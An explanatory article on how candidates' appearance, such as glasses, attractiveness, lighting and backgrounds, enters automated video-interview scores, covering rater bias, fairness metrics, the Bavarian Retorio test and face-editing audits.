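# Appearance in Automated Job Interview Scoring: How It Enters, What the Law Says, and How Models Are Corrected

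## How a recorded interview is scored, and what counts as job-relevant

In an asynchronous video interview, a job candidate records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Employers use these interviews mainly to narrow a large field of applicants before anyone meets them. A recruiter may watch the recording, or software may turn it into a hireability score, a number that indicates how strongly the employer should consider the candidate.

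The recording also shows a face, clothing, perhaps glasses, and the room behind the candidate. Little of this bears on how well a person would do most jobs. Researchers and journalists have tested whether scoring systems respond to these cues, lawyers have asked when such a response breaks the law, and engineers have tried to remove it. These are separate matters, because a scoring system may mark down people with glasses without breaking any law, and a correction that evens out results between men and women may leave the penalty for glasses unchanged.

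### From question to cut-off

HireVue, an American vendor whose platform has hosted more than 40 million video interviews, describes its scoring process in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025). Candidates typically answer four to six questions, each written to assess one competency, such as adaptability or teamwork. Speech recognition software transcribes each answer. A language model converts the transcript into a list of 768 numbers, called a representation, and a regression model computes a competency score from those numbers.

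The regression model learned its weights from the marks of about 60 trained raters, who scored recorded answers on five-level scales from "novice" to "expert". Two or three raters marked each answer, and HireVue has 99,411 of these training ratings. Its models' scores correlate with the ratings at 0.69 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the models account for a little under half of their variation. The correlation doesn't measure how well people with high scores went on to do the job.

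HireVue advises employers to hide the numeric score and show a tier, such as top, middle or bottom. Its 2026 guide for corporate customers stresses that the employer sets the thresholds. Small scoring errors can change the result for the few candidates near a threshold. If the cut-off is 3.5, an appearance effect of 0.1 can decide whether a candidate at 3.45 passes, but not whether one at 4.5 does.

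HireVue scores only words. In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) built a research system that used words, voice and picture. They recruited 733 people, mostly advanced undergraduates, for a mock interview with six questions about a generic team-leader job. At least three research assistants, usually four, rated each person on two five-point items: whether they would recommend hiring the person, and how well the person would perform. The researchers trained the system on the average rating.

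Software then extracted about 5,650 features from the words (mostly how often particular words and phrases occurred), 125 from the voice (such as loudness and small irregularities in the sound) and 250 from the picture. The picture features covered 20 facial muscle movements, the area of the face in the frame, and the motion of the face and upper body. The team trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on four fifths of the candidates and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with different groups until every candidate had been in a test group. Predictions from words alone had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the human ratings, compared with 0.35 for voice alone and 0.16 for picture alone. Combining all three gave 0.46, so in this sample the voice and picture features added almost nothing to the words.

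### How many employers use it, and who still scores the picture

*Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025) asked British employers how they select students and school leavers. Of 124 employers, 52% used recorded video interviews. Among those users, 73% left the assessment entirely to people, 21% combined people with a system, 3% used a fully automated system with preset rules, and 3% relied fully on AI. So software helped judge recorded answers at about one in seven of these employers. That share may grow, because 62% of employers expect to use AI somewhere in recruitment within five years, according to the Institute of Student Employers' *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025).

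Surveys of job seekers give a much higher figure. Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* reports a 2026 survey of 2,950 active job seekers by Greenhouse, a hiring-software company. The share who had been interviewed by an AI was 63%, up 13 percentage points in six months. The two surveys count different things. One large employer can put thousands of applicants through the same system, and "an AI interview" also includes programs that question candidates live by chat, voice or video. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, found in July 2026 that adoption of these programs was strongest in high-volume hiring. In a 2026 report by Resume Genius, a résumé company, 18% of the hiring managers polled said they used AI-assisted video interviews.

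It is harder to establish which products still score the video image. SHRM reported that HireVue had stopped analysing facial expressions. HireVue's 2026 guide lists facial expressions, body language, physical appearance and background among the factors its interview-scoring models do not use. A separate HireVue product scores the fluency and pronunciation of spoken English. SHRM also names Aon, a consultancy that sells hiring assessments, among the vendors that analyse word choice.

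Some companies still appear to use the picture when scoring interviews. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* reports an August 2025 poll by Resume.org, a résumé-building platform, of 1,399 American workers who knew their company's hiring practices. Of the companies that used AI for interviews, 59% assessed "tone or body language" and 58% collected facial recognition data. However, the first figure combines voice and picture, and the second may include software that only checks whether the person on camera is the person who applied. The account also names no products, so it doesn't show where the picture is scored.

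### Construct contamination

Suppose an employer wants to know how clearly candidates can explain a problem, and two candidates give word-for-word the same answer. The first sits facing a lamp. The second has a bright window behind her that leaves her face in shadow, so the software detects fewer smiles. If the first scores 3.8 and the second 3.4, the difference has nothing to do with clarity. Psychologists who study measurement call the quality a score should measure the construct, and they call it construct contamination when part of the score reflects something else. The opposite fault, construct deficiency, occurs when the score misses part of the construct, for instance because the transcript lost half a sentence.

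Contamination differs from bias between groups. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness*, reserve "bias" for systematic error that affects one group differently from another. Poor lighting that lowers the scores of men and women equally makes those scores inaccurate but, by this definition, not biased by sex.

Whether a cue is contamination depends on the job. Smiling may matter at a hotel reception desk but has no obvious bearing on laboratory work. HireVue's psychologists therefore begin with a job analysis, in which they and the employer decide which competencies the role needs. Job-relevant signals can also differ between groups. Booth and colleagues, in their study of mock interviews, give the example of a warehouse job that involves heavy lifting. Strength is relevant to that job but correlates with sex, so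 a model that scores strength may favour men even if it is never given a candidate's sex. American law can allow such a difference if the employer shows that strength is relevant to the job and a business necessity, which few employers could show for the shape of a face.

The human ratings are an imperfect guide to job relevance. In the mock interviews, hireability ratings correlated at 0.15 with candidates' scores on a test of general mental ability and at 0.22 with their verbal ability, although such tests are among the better predictors of job performance across occupations. The rest of a rating may still be relevant, since an interview can reveal qualities that an ability test misses. But a model that matched the ratings perfectly would also reproduce the effects of anything irrelevant that influenced the raters.

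Appearance can affect a score in three ways. Raters may favour good-looking candidates, and a model trained on their ratings will learn that preference as far as its inputs allow. A model may also use features taken directly from the face or the scene. One picture feature in the mock interviews, the area of the face, changes with how close a candidate sits to the camera. Other features may act as proxies, which carry information about a sensitive attribute such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability without naming it. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vocal timbre, from which a model can infer gender without a picture.

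Switching off the camera analysis closes only one of these routes. If raters watched the videos they marked, a candidate's looks could have influenced their ratings. A transcript-only model trained on those ratings could then reproduce only the part of that preference that correlates with differences in wording. That part is probably small, but it can't be assumed to be zero. Recruiters can also open the original recording after they have seen the score, and then they see the candidate's face.

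### Human interviewers and looks

*The Effects of Physical Attractiveness On Job-related Outcomes* (Hosoda, Stone-Romero and Coats, 2003) pooled experimental studies and found that attractive people fared better on a range of job-related outcomes. The weighted mean effect was d = 0.37, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.37 standard deviations. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen attractive candidate would come out ahead of a randomly chosen less attractive one in about 60% of pairings, compared with 50% if attractiveness had no effect. The advantage is modest but large enough to matter when many applicants compete for a few places.

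Hosoda and colleagues found that attractiveness influenced professionals as much as college students, and that it mattered as much for men as for women. The effect was smaller in the more recent studies, which date from before 2003.

*The Beauty Bias and Leader Emergence* (2025), a meta-analysis in the Journal of Management, examines a related question, how looks affect who is seen as a leader. A Texas A&M University press release, *‘Beauty bias’ strongly shapes who we view as leaders* (Lawson, 2025), says it covered 65 studies and calls the effect surprisingly strong. PsyPost reports a meta-analysis on service work, covering 54 articles and more than 41,000 participants. Attractiveness helped on average there too, but inconsistently, and it sometimes backfired. These findings give good reason to suspect that looks affect the ratings used to train scoring models, but the size of the effect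 in any particular set of ratings depends on who the raters were, what they could see and how they had been trained.

### Measuring fairness

Most tests of a scoring system compare groups. The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who are selected. If 50 men and 50 women apply and the employer selects 3 men and 7 women, the rates are 0.06 and 0.14. The adverse impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.43. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in United States law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

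The ratio is unstable with numbers this small. If ten places went to the hundred applicants by lottery, a split at least as uneven as three to seven would occur about 32% of the time. HireVue therefore also uses statistical tests, including Fisher's exact test, which calculates this kind of probability.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Researchers often report departures from it as the difference between the rates (8 percentage points in the example) instead of their ratio. Fabris and colleagues warn that the difference can hide a large disparity when few people are selected. Rates of 2% and 0.5% differ by only 1.5 points, but a member of the first group is four times as likely to be selected.

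Equal opportunity requires selecting the same share of deserving candidates in each group. In interview scoring, human ratings usually determine who counts as deserving, so if raters unfairly marked down a group, the calculation leaves out the members they wrongly rejected.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can conflict. Suppose raters consider 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women suitable. A system that selects 20 suitable men and all 20 suitable women satisfies demographic parity but not equal opportunity, because it selects only half of the suitable men. If it selects 20 suitable men and 10 suitable women, it satisfies equal opportunity, but the adverse impact ratio drops to 0.5. Equal opportunity here requires selecting twice as many suitable men as suitable women, so a system can meet both standards only if it also selects unsuitable women or selects nobody.

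Gender predictability measures how well a scoring model's input features predict a candidate's gender. Researchers train a second model to predict gender from the same features. They report its performance as an AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than it rates a randomly chosen man. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the features fully reveal gender.

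The mock interviews show how much this measure can differ from the adverse impact ratio. Booth and colleagues matched 262 men with 262 women so that the two groups had almost the same average human rating, and then simulated selecting the top tenth. The second model predicted gender almost perfectly from the voice features (AUROC 0.99), yet the hireability model trained on those features had an average adverse impact ratio of 0.87 over 100 repetitions, above the 0.8 threshold. The second model predicted gender less well from the picture features (AUROC 0.79), but the hireability model trained on them had a much worse ratio of 0.52. Selecting by the human ratings would have given a ratio of 1.0, so a gap in average ratings cannot explain the result. A model can use features that reveal gender to treat men and women differently, but whether it does so depends on the weights it learns.

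All of these measures can miss an appearance effect entirely. Suppose there are 50 men and 50 women, with 20 suitable candidates in each group, and 10 of those 20 wear glasses. A scorer selects only the suitable candidates without glasses. It selects 10 men and 10 women, so the adverse impact ratio is 1 and demographic parity holds. It selects half of the suitable candidates in each group, so equal opportunity holds as well. If its features carry no information about gender, the AUROC is 0.5. Yet the scorer has rejected 20 suitable people because they wear glasses. A counterfactual test would expose this fault by comparing the scores for the same candidate giving the same answer with and without glasses.

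## How looks enter the human ratings that models learn from

A model learns more of the raters' preference for good looks when its inputs reveal more about how candidates look. Suppose two candidates give answers worth 3.5 on a five-point scale, but raters give one of them an extra 0.3 points for good looks. A model that can tell from the video which candidate is good-looking minimizes its error by predicting 3.8 for that candidate and 3.5 for the other.

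If half of all candidates are good-looking and nothing in the model's inputs reveals which ones, the best prediction is 3.65 for everyone, and neither group benefits from the bonus. Most real inputs partly reveal looks. If a feature of the recording indicates looks correctly for 80% of candidates in each group, the model will predict 3.74 when the feature indicates good looks and 3.56 when it doesn't. Good-looking candidates will average 3.70 and the others 3.60, a gap of a little over a third of the original bonus.

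A model that gave both candidates the 3.5 they deserved would miss one of the human ratings by 0.3, because that rating includes a bonus for looks. A model that reproduced the bonus would therefore look more accurate when measured against the ratings.

Averaging several raters' marks, as developers usually do, removes only part of the error. The mark that rater *i* gives can be written as

*mark* = *q* + *b* + *eᵢ*

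where *q* is the quality of the answer, *b* is a bias that all the raters share, and *eᵢ* is rater *i*'s own error. If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average of *n* raters has an error of 0.6/√*n*. That is 0.27 with five raters and 0.06 with a hundred. The shared bias *b* is 0.3 in both cases. Averaging does cancel tastes that differ, for instance when one rater likes beards and another dislikes them. It can't cancel a preference that nearly everyone has, and the experiments that Hosoda and colleagues pooled suggest that attractiveness is such a preference. Good agreement between raters is no reassurance either, because people who favour the same faces agree more closely than they otherwise would.

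### The ETS interviews

In *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019) looked for this kind of bias in interview ratings at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. An earlier ETS project had recruited 260 people across the United States to record answers to eight questions for an entry-level office job. The software could not extract usable features from about a tenth of the recordings, sometimes because of dim lighting, which left 1,887 answers from 254 people. The same five raters scored every answer on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the five scores for each answer and split the answers at the median into "above average" and "below average".

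In a separate exercise, two other people coded each candidate's appearance and accent, and the appearance of the room. Cohen's kappa measures how much the two coders agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the coders recorded | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | male, female | .99 |
| Wall behind the candidate | blank, almost blank, many items | .76 |
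| Race | five groups | .72 |
| Weight | five levels, from very thin to obese | .70 |
| Age | six bands | .69 |
| Visible setting | full room, part of room, only wall | .62 |
| Attractiveness | five levels | .49 |
| Accent | typical American, other American, international | .32 |
| Facial stigma | yes, no | .13 |

The coders agreed only moderately on attractiveness. Such noise usually makes a real effect look smaller than it is, so the low kappa alone is not a reason to dismiss an effect.

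The team then trained several models to predict the above-or-below-average label from these codes, with no information about what a candidate said or did. A random forest reached an F1 score of .742, compared with .727 for a neural network trained on features of the recordings and .675 for labeling every answer above average.

F1 combines precision (the share of the model's "above average" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of above-average answers that it finds). It overstates how well the simple strategy performs, because that strategy has perfect recall and a precision of .51 without using any information. The published precision and recall figures imply that the random forest classified about 74% of answers correctly, compared with 65% for the recording model and 51% for the simple strategy. The advantage of the codes over the recordings is therefore larger than the F1 scores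 suggest.

Leong and colleagues also gave a random forest both the codes and the recording model's prediction, and estimated how much it relied on each. The prediction had the highest importance weight, .09, followed by attractiveness at .06. All the codes together had .27. In one case they examined closely, the label "unattractive" added 14 percentage points to the probability of a below-average score.

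The result suggests that the raters cared more about the candidate's looks and surroundings than about any behaviour that the software could measure, but the codes may instead have predicted the scores by identifying the candidate. A person's codes were the same for all of their answers, and the researchers split the data by answer, not by person. When they tested a model on one answer, the training data typically contained about six others by the same candidate.

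The nine codes allow 81,000 combinations, so many of the 254 people probably had a combination of their own. For example, only one candidate might be an overweight woman in her late forties with a Southern accent and a blank wall behind her. If she speaks well and six of her answers in the training data have above-average scores, the model can learn that this combination goes with high scores. It can then classify her seventh answer correctly, even if no rater cared about her weight, age, accent or wall. For 102 of the 254 people, every answer fell on the same side of the median, so recognising the person was enough to get all of their answers right.

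The other models' results fit this explanation. Logistic regression adds up a separate weight for each code and can't easily store particular combinations. Its F1 was only .572, or about 57% of answers correct. A nearest-neighbour model, which looks for the most similar cases in the training data, reached .713. If the raters had simply preferred attractive or slim candidates, logistic regression should have picked up much of that preference, though it would miss a penalty that depended on a combination, such as one for overweight women but not overweight men. Its result is consistent with a modest effect of appearance on the ratings, but not with the large one that the random forest seems to show.

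Leong and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data, and they leave open whether the result would hold for new candidates. Keeping all of each person's answers in either the training data or the test data would have tested this, but it would not have shown that looks caused the scores. A candidate with a tidy wall may also have prepared better, and the researchers suggest that some codes may stand in for job-relevant qualities that their recording model missed.

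They also found almost no agreement between the codes and the recording model's predictions (kappa of at most .04). This is at most weak evidence that the model inherited little of whatever bias the ratings contained, because kappa measures whether two sets of labels match, and here the codes had up to six levels while the predictions were yes or no.

### Strangers judging YouTube clips

First Impressions is a far larger dataset, and ChaLearn, a non-profit that organises machine-learning competitions, made it public. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes it as 10,000 clips, about 15 seconds long on average, from more than 3,000 YouTube videos in which people talk to the camera in English. Around 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched the clips in pairs and chose which person seemed more friendly, authentic,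 organised, comfortable and imaginative. They also answered the question "Who would you rather invite for a job interview?" They could answer "don't know" to any question. Each of the 321,684 pairs went to a single worker, so the average clip was in about 64 comparisons.

A model needs a score for each clip, not a list of choices. The team therefore fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives every clip a score *s* and assumes that a worker prefers clip A to clip B with probability

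*P*(A over B) = e^(*s*_A) / (e^(*s*_A) + e^(*s*_B))

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a clip that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The team found the scores that made the workers' actual choices most probable, then rescaled those scores to run from 0 to 1.

These scores record impressions, not suitability for work. The workers had no job description or CV, and the speakers weren't applying for jobs. Many were giving beauty tips or answering viewers' questions, and how well any of them does a job is unknown. The workers' choices about whom to interview also seem to have captured little beyond the general impression a speaker made, because the five trait scores account for 91% of the variation in the interview score.

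Raters agreed only moderately on these impressions. Escalante and colleagues asked 12 people to judge the same 100 pairs and measured their disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.72 for "organised" to 0.85 for "imaginative". A split of about 80 to 20 between two options would score about 0.72. The group agreed more than chance would predict, but a single worker's choice was still a noisy measurement.

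The picture predicted the ratings better than the words did. On the competition's accuracy scale, predicting the average interview score for every clip scored 0.882. A model using only the words scored 0.887, one using only the sound scored 0.903, and one using only the picture scored 0.908. Words were the best predictor in Booth and colleagues' mock interviews, where raters could judge answers to questions about a job as well as looks and sound. Part of the picture's advantage may also come from recognition, as in the ETS data, because 84% of the test clips came from the same video as a training clip.

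### Whom the workers preferred

Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020), in *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, re-examined the workers' original choices. Women appear in 55% of the clips. By the dataset's labels, 86% of the speakers are white, 11% African-American and 3% Asian. The table shows the workers' answers to the interview question for pairs of speakers from different groups. The last column shows how often each group had the higher score after those answers were converted to scores. Its percentages add up to less than 100% because some clips tied.

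| Groups compared | Workers' choices (%) | Higher score after conversion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 51.8 and 48.2 | 53.6 and 44.7 |
| White and African-American | 53.0 and 47.0 | 56.8 and 41.4 |
| Asian and white | 50.9 and 49.1 | 49.8 and 48.3 |
| Asian and African-American | 53.3 and 46.7 | 60.9 and 37.2 |
| White women and African-American women | 54.4 and 45.6 | 60.5 and 37.7 |
| White men and African-American men | 51.2 and 48.8 | 51.3 and 47.0 |

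The preference for white over African-American speakers was much stronger among women than among men. An analysis of ethnicity alone would have hidden this difference by averaging across women and men. An earlier analysis, summarised in the survey *First Impressions* (2018), found that gender mattered more than ethnicity in this dataset, but it relied on correlations across all the clips, which understate a gap that affects a small group. In the direct comparisons, the gap was 6 points between white and African-American speakers and 3.6 points between women and men.

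Jacques Junior and colleagues warn that converting comparisons to scores can magnify bias. This is probably because the conversion, like averaging, removes the randomness of individual choices but keeps the preferences that workers share. Suppose 60% of workers would prefer clip A to clip B. A single worker will choose A six times in ten, but a score built from dozens of comparisons will put A ahead almost every time. An employer who ranks candidates by such scores therefore applies the shared preference more consistently than a single worker would.

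The team used a second model to estimate the attractiveness of each face, trained on 5,500 photographs that 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27 had scored from 1 to 5. The team compared only white speakers of the same sex, so that neither ethnicity nor gender could account for the result. Workers chose the more attractive person more often as the difference in estimated attractiveness grew, and the trend was strongest when both speakers were women. Workers also tended to favour the older of two men and the younger of two women.

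*On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) links the influence of appearance to the halo effect, the tendency to let an overall impression influence judgements of specific traits. This would fit the close connection between the interview choice and the five traits. Another possible explanation is that speakers with attractive faces also had better lighting or more practice in front of a camera, and the lighting may also have affected the attractiveness model's estimates. The trend is less certain for very large differences in attractiveness, because few pairs differed that much.

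### What trained models did with the preferences

Later work on the dataset includes attempts to correct these biases and a test of models without any correction. For the test, researchers rebuilt two models from ChaLearn's 2017 competition and compared the models' scores with the workers'. The winning model, from two Turkish universities, used features from the face, the voice and the scene behind the speaker. The other, from the University of Rochester, used the face, the voice and simple statistics about the words. The researchers had to replace some of the original software, so the copies may not be exact.

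Both models enlarged women's advantage. The adverse impact ratio for men stayed above the 0.8 threshold in the workers' scores but fell below it in several comparisons of the models' scores. The winning model also lowered the ratio for African-American speakers to below 0.8. The mean squared error, which the models were designed to minimise, was much less sensitive to these group differences, so a developer who watched only that error could easily have missed them.

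The models' scores also varied less than the workers' scores, which may partly explain why the disparity grew. Suppose women average 0.52 and men 0.48, the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, and an employer invites everyone above 0.50. About 55% of women and 45% of men are invited, so the ratio of men's rate to women's is 0.81. Now suppose a model reproduces the gap between the averages but only some of the variation within each group, and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.10. Then 58% of women and 42% of men are invited, and the ratio drops to 0.73, because the same gap is larger relative to the spread of scores within each group.

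The workers gave Asian speakers slightly higher interview scores than white speakers, but both models gave them lower ones. The Rochester model's interview scores differed from the workers' for Asian speakers (effect size −0.3) and African-American speakers (−0.4), but not for white speakers. Apparently, a model that has few examples of a group to learn from can produce a disadvantage that its training ratings don't contain. The evidence for this is weak, because at 3% of the dataset, Asian speakers would account for only about 60 of the 2,000 test clips, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

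They also looked at 29 companies that sold automated selection tools. At least 15 used video of applicants, and at least one had initially trained its model on First Impressions, which records strangers' reactions to YouTube clips. Eleven disclosed little or nothing about how their products worked.

### Who the raters are

Different groups of raters might share different biases. In a Brookings Institution working paper, *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) compared graders in two countries. The interviews came from Aspiring Minds, an Indian assessment company whose software scores candidates' words, voices and facial expressions. Two of the five authors worked for the company, which also had the opportunity to review the paper.

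The team randomly selected 100 interviews from a pool of 810 job seekers. The graders in the United States were 926 Mechanical Turk workers, who did not need hiring experience. The graders in India were 1,133 people recruited for being full-time employees with human resources experience. Each grader judged three candidates from a transcript, an audio recording or a video, and rated how likely they would be to hire each one on a seven-point scale. The graders also completed questionnaires about their attitudes and how they make decisions. The published analysis covers the audio and video groups.

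In both the United States and India, graders gave higher marks if they trusted their feelings, always sought the best possible option, or believed in the superiority of their own culture. Other effects appeared in only one country. American graders with strong patriotic feelings gave lower marks, and those with more authoritarian views gave higher ones. Indian graders who more strongly supported women's rights gave lower marks. The paper reports a positive effect of numeracy among American graders in one place and a negative effect in another, so that result is unusable as it stands.

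Most of these differences are in how strict graders are and have no direct connection with a candidate's looks. They largely average out when a company assigns graders at random from a varied pool, but some become part of the graders' shared bias if the company recruits them all from one country or profession.

Seeing the candidates rather than only hearing them made no significant difference to the average mark in either country. This doesn't rule out an effect of looks, because video could raise some candidates' marks and lower others' by the same amount. The graders recorded how warm each candidate seemed, and those who seemed warmer got higher marks, but the study didn't measure attractiveness.

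Teodorescu and colleagues also conclude that the company's software corrects several human biases. They subtracted each human mark from the machine's score for the same candidate and found that the effects of the graders' traits changed sign. But those effects would have changed sign whatever the machine's scores were, even if they were random, because the software gives a candidate the same score regardless of who the human grader is. Suppose that score is 5, and that a grader who trusts feelings gives the candidate 6 while another gives 5. The differences are −1 and 0, so a trait that raised the human mark appears to lower the difference.

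The paper's finding on video and gender has a similar problem. For male candidates, the machine's score minus the human mark was larger with video than with sound alone, and the authors suggest humans may favour men on video. But by their formula, a larger difference means the human mark was lower relative to the machine's score, which would point to a disadvantage for men.

For the company's original training data, at least three people with experience in human resources or training in psychology rated each video. The company dropped raters whose marks correlated with the others' at less than 0.5, or differed from them by more than one point on average on a five-point scale. This filter removes careless raters, but it can also remove a fair one. The company would rarely drop a rater who ignored looks if the others all gave a bonus of 0.3 points for looks, but it would if their shared preference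 were much stronger.

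## The Bavarian test of Retorio: glasses, headscarf and bookshelf

In February 2021 Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), Bavaria's public broadcaster, reported a counterfactual test of a commercial video personality scorer made by the Munich start-up Retorio. A counterfactual test changes one thing about a candidate and holds the rest fixed. Comparing different people can't settle whether looks affect a score, because people who look different may also speak and behave differently.

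Retorio's software estimated the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings). In an interview with Munich Startup, the founders said a short application video was enough to recognise important traits reliably. BR's article *Objective or Biased* quotes the company's promise that its process would be "faster, but also more objective and fair". Retorio's website showed the logos of Lufthansa and BMW.

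### One change at a time

The reporters produced several hundred clips, according to Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a guide to investigating algorithms. For some, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, with the same words and the same manner each time. For the others, video producers recorded a diverse group of people and then altered the recordings, for instance by replacing the background. Each comparison changed a single factor. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* gives the direction of the main results:

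| Person | Change | Effect on the trait scores |
|---|---|---|
| White actress | Glasses | Less conscientious |
| White actress | Headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| Black woman | Darker picture | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Asian man | Bookshelf or art instead of a plain background | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

BR describes some of the differences as considerable, but not all of them counted against the candidate. Employers usually prefer low neuroticism, so the headscarf probably improved the actress's profile.

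The edited recordings are stronger evidence than the actress's performances, because an actress can't repeat an answer exactly. If her conscientiousness score varied between takes in the same clothes with a standard deviation of 4 points on a 100-point scale, the difference between two takes would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. A 6-point drop with glasses could then easily be chance. With ten takes in each outfit, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages would be 1.8 points, and a 6-point drop would be unlikely to be chance. BR's guide doesn't give the number of takes per outfit. The bookshelf result doesn't depend on that number, because the man's face, words and movements were identical in both versions.

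One person's scores can't show whether darkening the video affects applicants differently by race. If darkening lowers a Black woman's score and a white woman's score by 5 points each, the software penalises poor lighting. If it lowers the white woman's score by only 1 point, the software penalises the Black woman more, and the next step would be to repeat the comparison with many people.

Inverse also reports that changes to the sound had little effect, and treats this as odd because the company said its software analysed voices. Whether it is odd depends on what the reporters changed. Background hiss should not affect the score, but mumbling an answer instead of giving it confidently should, if the software analyses speech.

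### "Just like in a normal job interview"

Retorio replied that such factors count "just like in a normal job interview". The company accepted that clothing and surroundings affect the assessment, and defended this by comparison with human interviewers. BR didn't test that comparison. A test would need to show recruiters the same pairs of clips and measure whether their judgements shift in the same direction and by a similar amount.

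Even perfect agreement with recruiters wouldn't show that the software measures anything relevant to a job. In *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness*, Booth and colleagues cite a mock-interview experiment in which automated assessments rated men well above women on professional, social and communication skills. The experimenters suspected that gender stereotypes had influenced the human ratings used to build the model.

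The comparison with recruiters is also a weak defence of a personality test. Conscientiousness is supposed to be fairly stable, and adding a bookshelf behind a man in a video doesn't make him more conscientious. At least one of his two scores must therefore be wrong, regardless of how a recruiter would have judged him.

BR's experiment couldn't show whether bookshelves say something about real candidates, because the producers assigned the backgrounds. Real candidates choose their own surroundings, and those with orderly bookshelves may be more conscientious on average. Even if they are, software that relied on the bookshelf would still misjudge a conscientious person who records in a shared bedroom, and the bookshelf would stop being informative once candidates learned to use a virtual background.

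Retorio's reply is also hard to reconcile with its *Template external applicant*, a letter for employers to send to candidates. The letter promises "an unbiased assessment" and compares the software to a colleague "who is not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect". BR's results for glasses and bookshelves contradict the promise of an unbiased assessment, in the ordinary sense of the word, but not the claim about gender, skin color and dialect.

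Retorio's FAQ now presents its software as a training platform that gives staff feedback on their behaviour, but also describes using it to pre-screen video applications. Retorio's *Video recruitment done right* tells employers to "hire for personality & behavior". These pages are undated, so they don't show which hiring features the company still sells in late 2026. European law now bans most software that infers emotions at work.

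### What a counterfactual test can prove

For one candidate, the effect of an item such as glasses is

*effect* = *S*(recording with the item) − *S*(recording without it)

where *S* is the score. A medical trial can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same moment, but software can score both versions of a recording. If it always gives an identical recording the same score, any difference must come from the edit. The tester needs no access to the code or the training data. Nor does the test rely on human ratings.

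*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a paper on software that sorts job applications, contrasts this kind of test with two more demanding standards. Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly, so someone must first define which candidates are similar for a given job. Counterfactual fairness, in its original sense, requires that the decision stay the same in a world where the candidate had a different sex or ethnicity. Testing this requires a causal model of everything the difference would have changed, perhaps including the candidate's schooling and voice. The paper's own test checks only whether the scorer's use of proxies for a sensitive attribute changed a particular decision. BR was able to answer its question because it was similarly narrow.

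The test can't show that an employer rejected anyone because of glasses. According to Retorio's *Personal Interview* help page, the software compares candidates with a target profile set by the employer and suggests questions for a later interview. A lower conscientiousness score might rule out a candidate for one job, prompt an extra question for another and make no difference for a third. To find out whether glasses affected hiring, an investigator would need real applications and the employers' decisions on them.

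Whether an item harms a group also depends on how common it is in each group. Suppose a bookshelf adds 8 points to the score of any candidate who has one in view, and 60% of candidates from richer homes do, compared with 30% of those from poorer homes. The bookshelf then gives the richer group an average advantage of (0.6 − 0.3) × 8 = 2.4 points. If bookshelves were equally common in both groups, they would create no gap.

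### Altering the face with a neural network

Testing for age, sex or ethnicity is harder than testing for glasses or backgrounds, because nobody can record the same answer as a different person. In *Behind the Screens*, Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025) used a neural network to edit the faces instead. They used the 6,680 YouTube clips from First Impressions in which the speaker faced the camera. They scored the clips with their own model, which predicted the Big Five traits and the interview score from the face, the scene, the sound and the words. They also tested a version that used only the face.

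The editing relied on a generative adversarial network. In such a system, one network generates images while another tries to tell them from real photographs, and the contest teaches the first to produce convincing faces. Mujtaba and Mahapatra found, for each video frame, a list of numbers *z* from which the generator *G* could reproduce the face. They then changed those numbers and generated a new face:

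*new face* = *G*(*z* + *λα*)

Here *α* is a direction that separates, for example, faces labelled male from faces labelled female, and *λ* sets how far the edit goes. Because the reproduction is never perfect, the baseline was reconstructed faces with sex, age and ethnicity unchanged.

They edited men to look like women, African-American speakers to look like the white and Asian majority, and people aged 40 or over to look younger. The other clips kept their reconstructed faces. They then simulated selecting the 200 clips with the highest interview scores. Each ratio below is the edited group's selection rate divided by everyone else's, so it can exceed 1. The numbers of clips are calculated from the published ratios and group sizes.

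| Group edited | Face only: clips selected | Face only: ratio | All inputs: clips selected | All inputs: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 34 → 140 | 0.29 → 3.31 | 47 → 112 | 0.44 → 1.80 |
| African-American speakers | 8 → 27 | 0.29 → 1.08 | 11 → 12 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| Aged 40 or over | 0 → 5 | 0.00 → 0.61 | 9 → 3 | 1.12 → 0.36 |

The edit quadrupled the number of men the face-only model selected and more than doubled the number the full model selected. The speakers, their words and their voices stayed the same, so both models must have responded to something in the edited faces.

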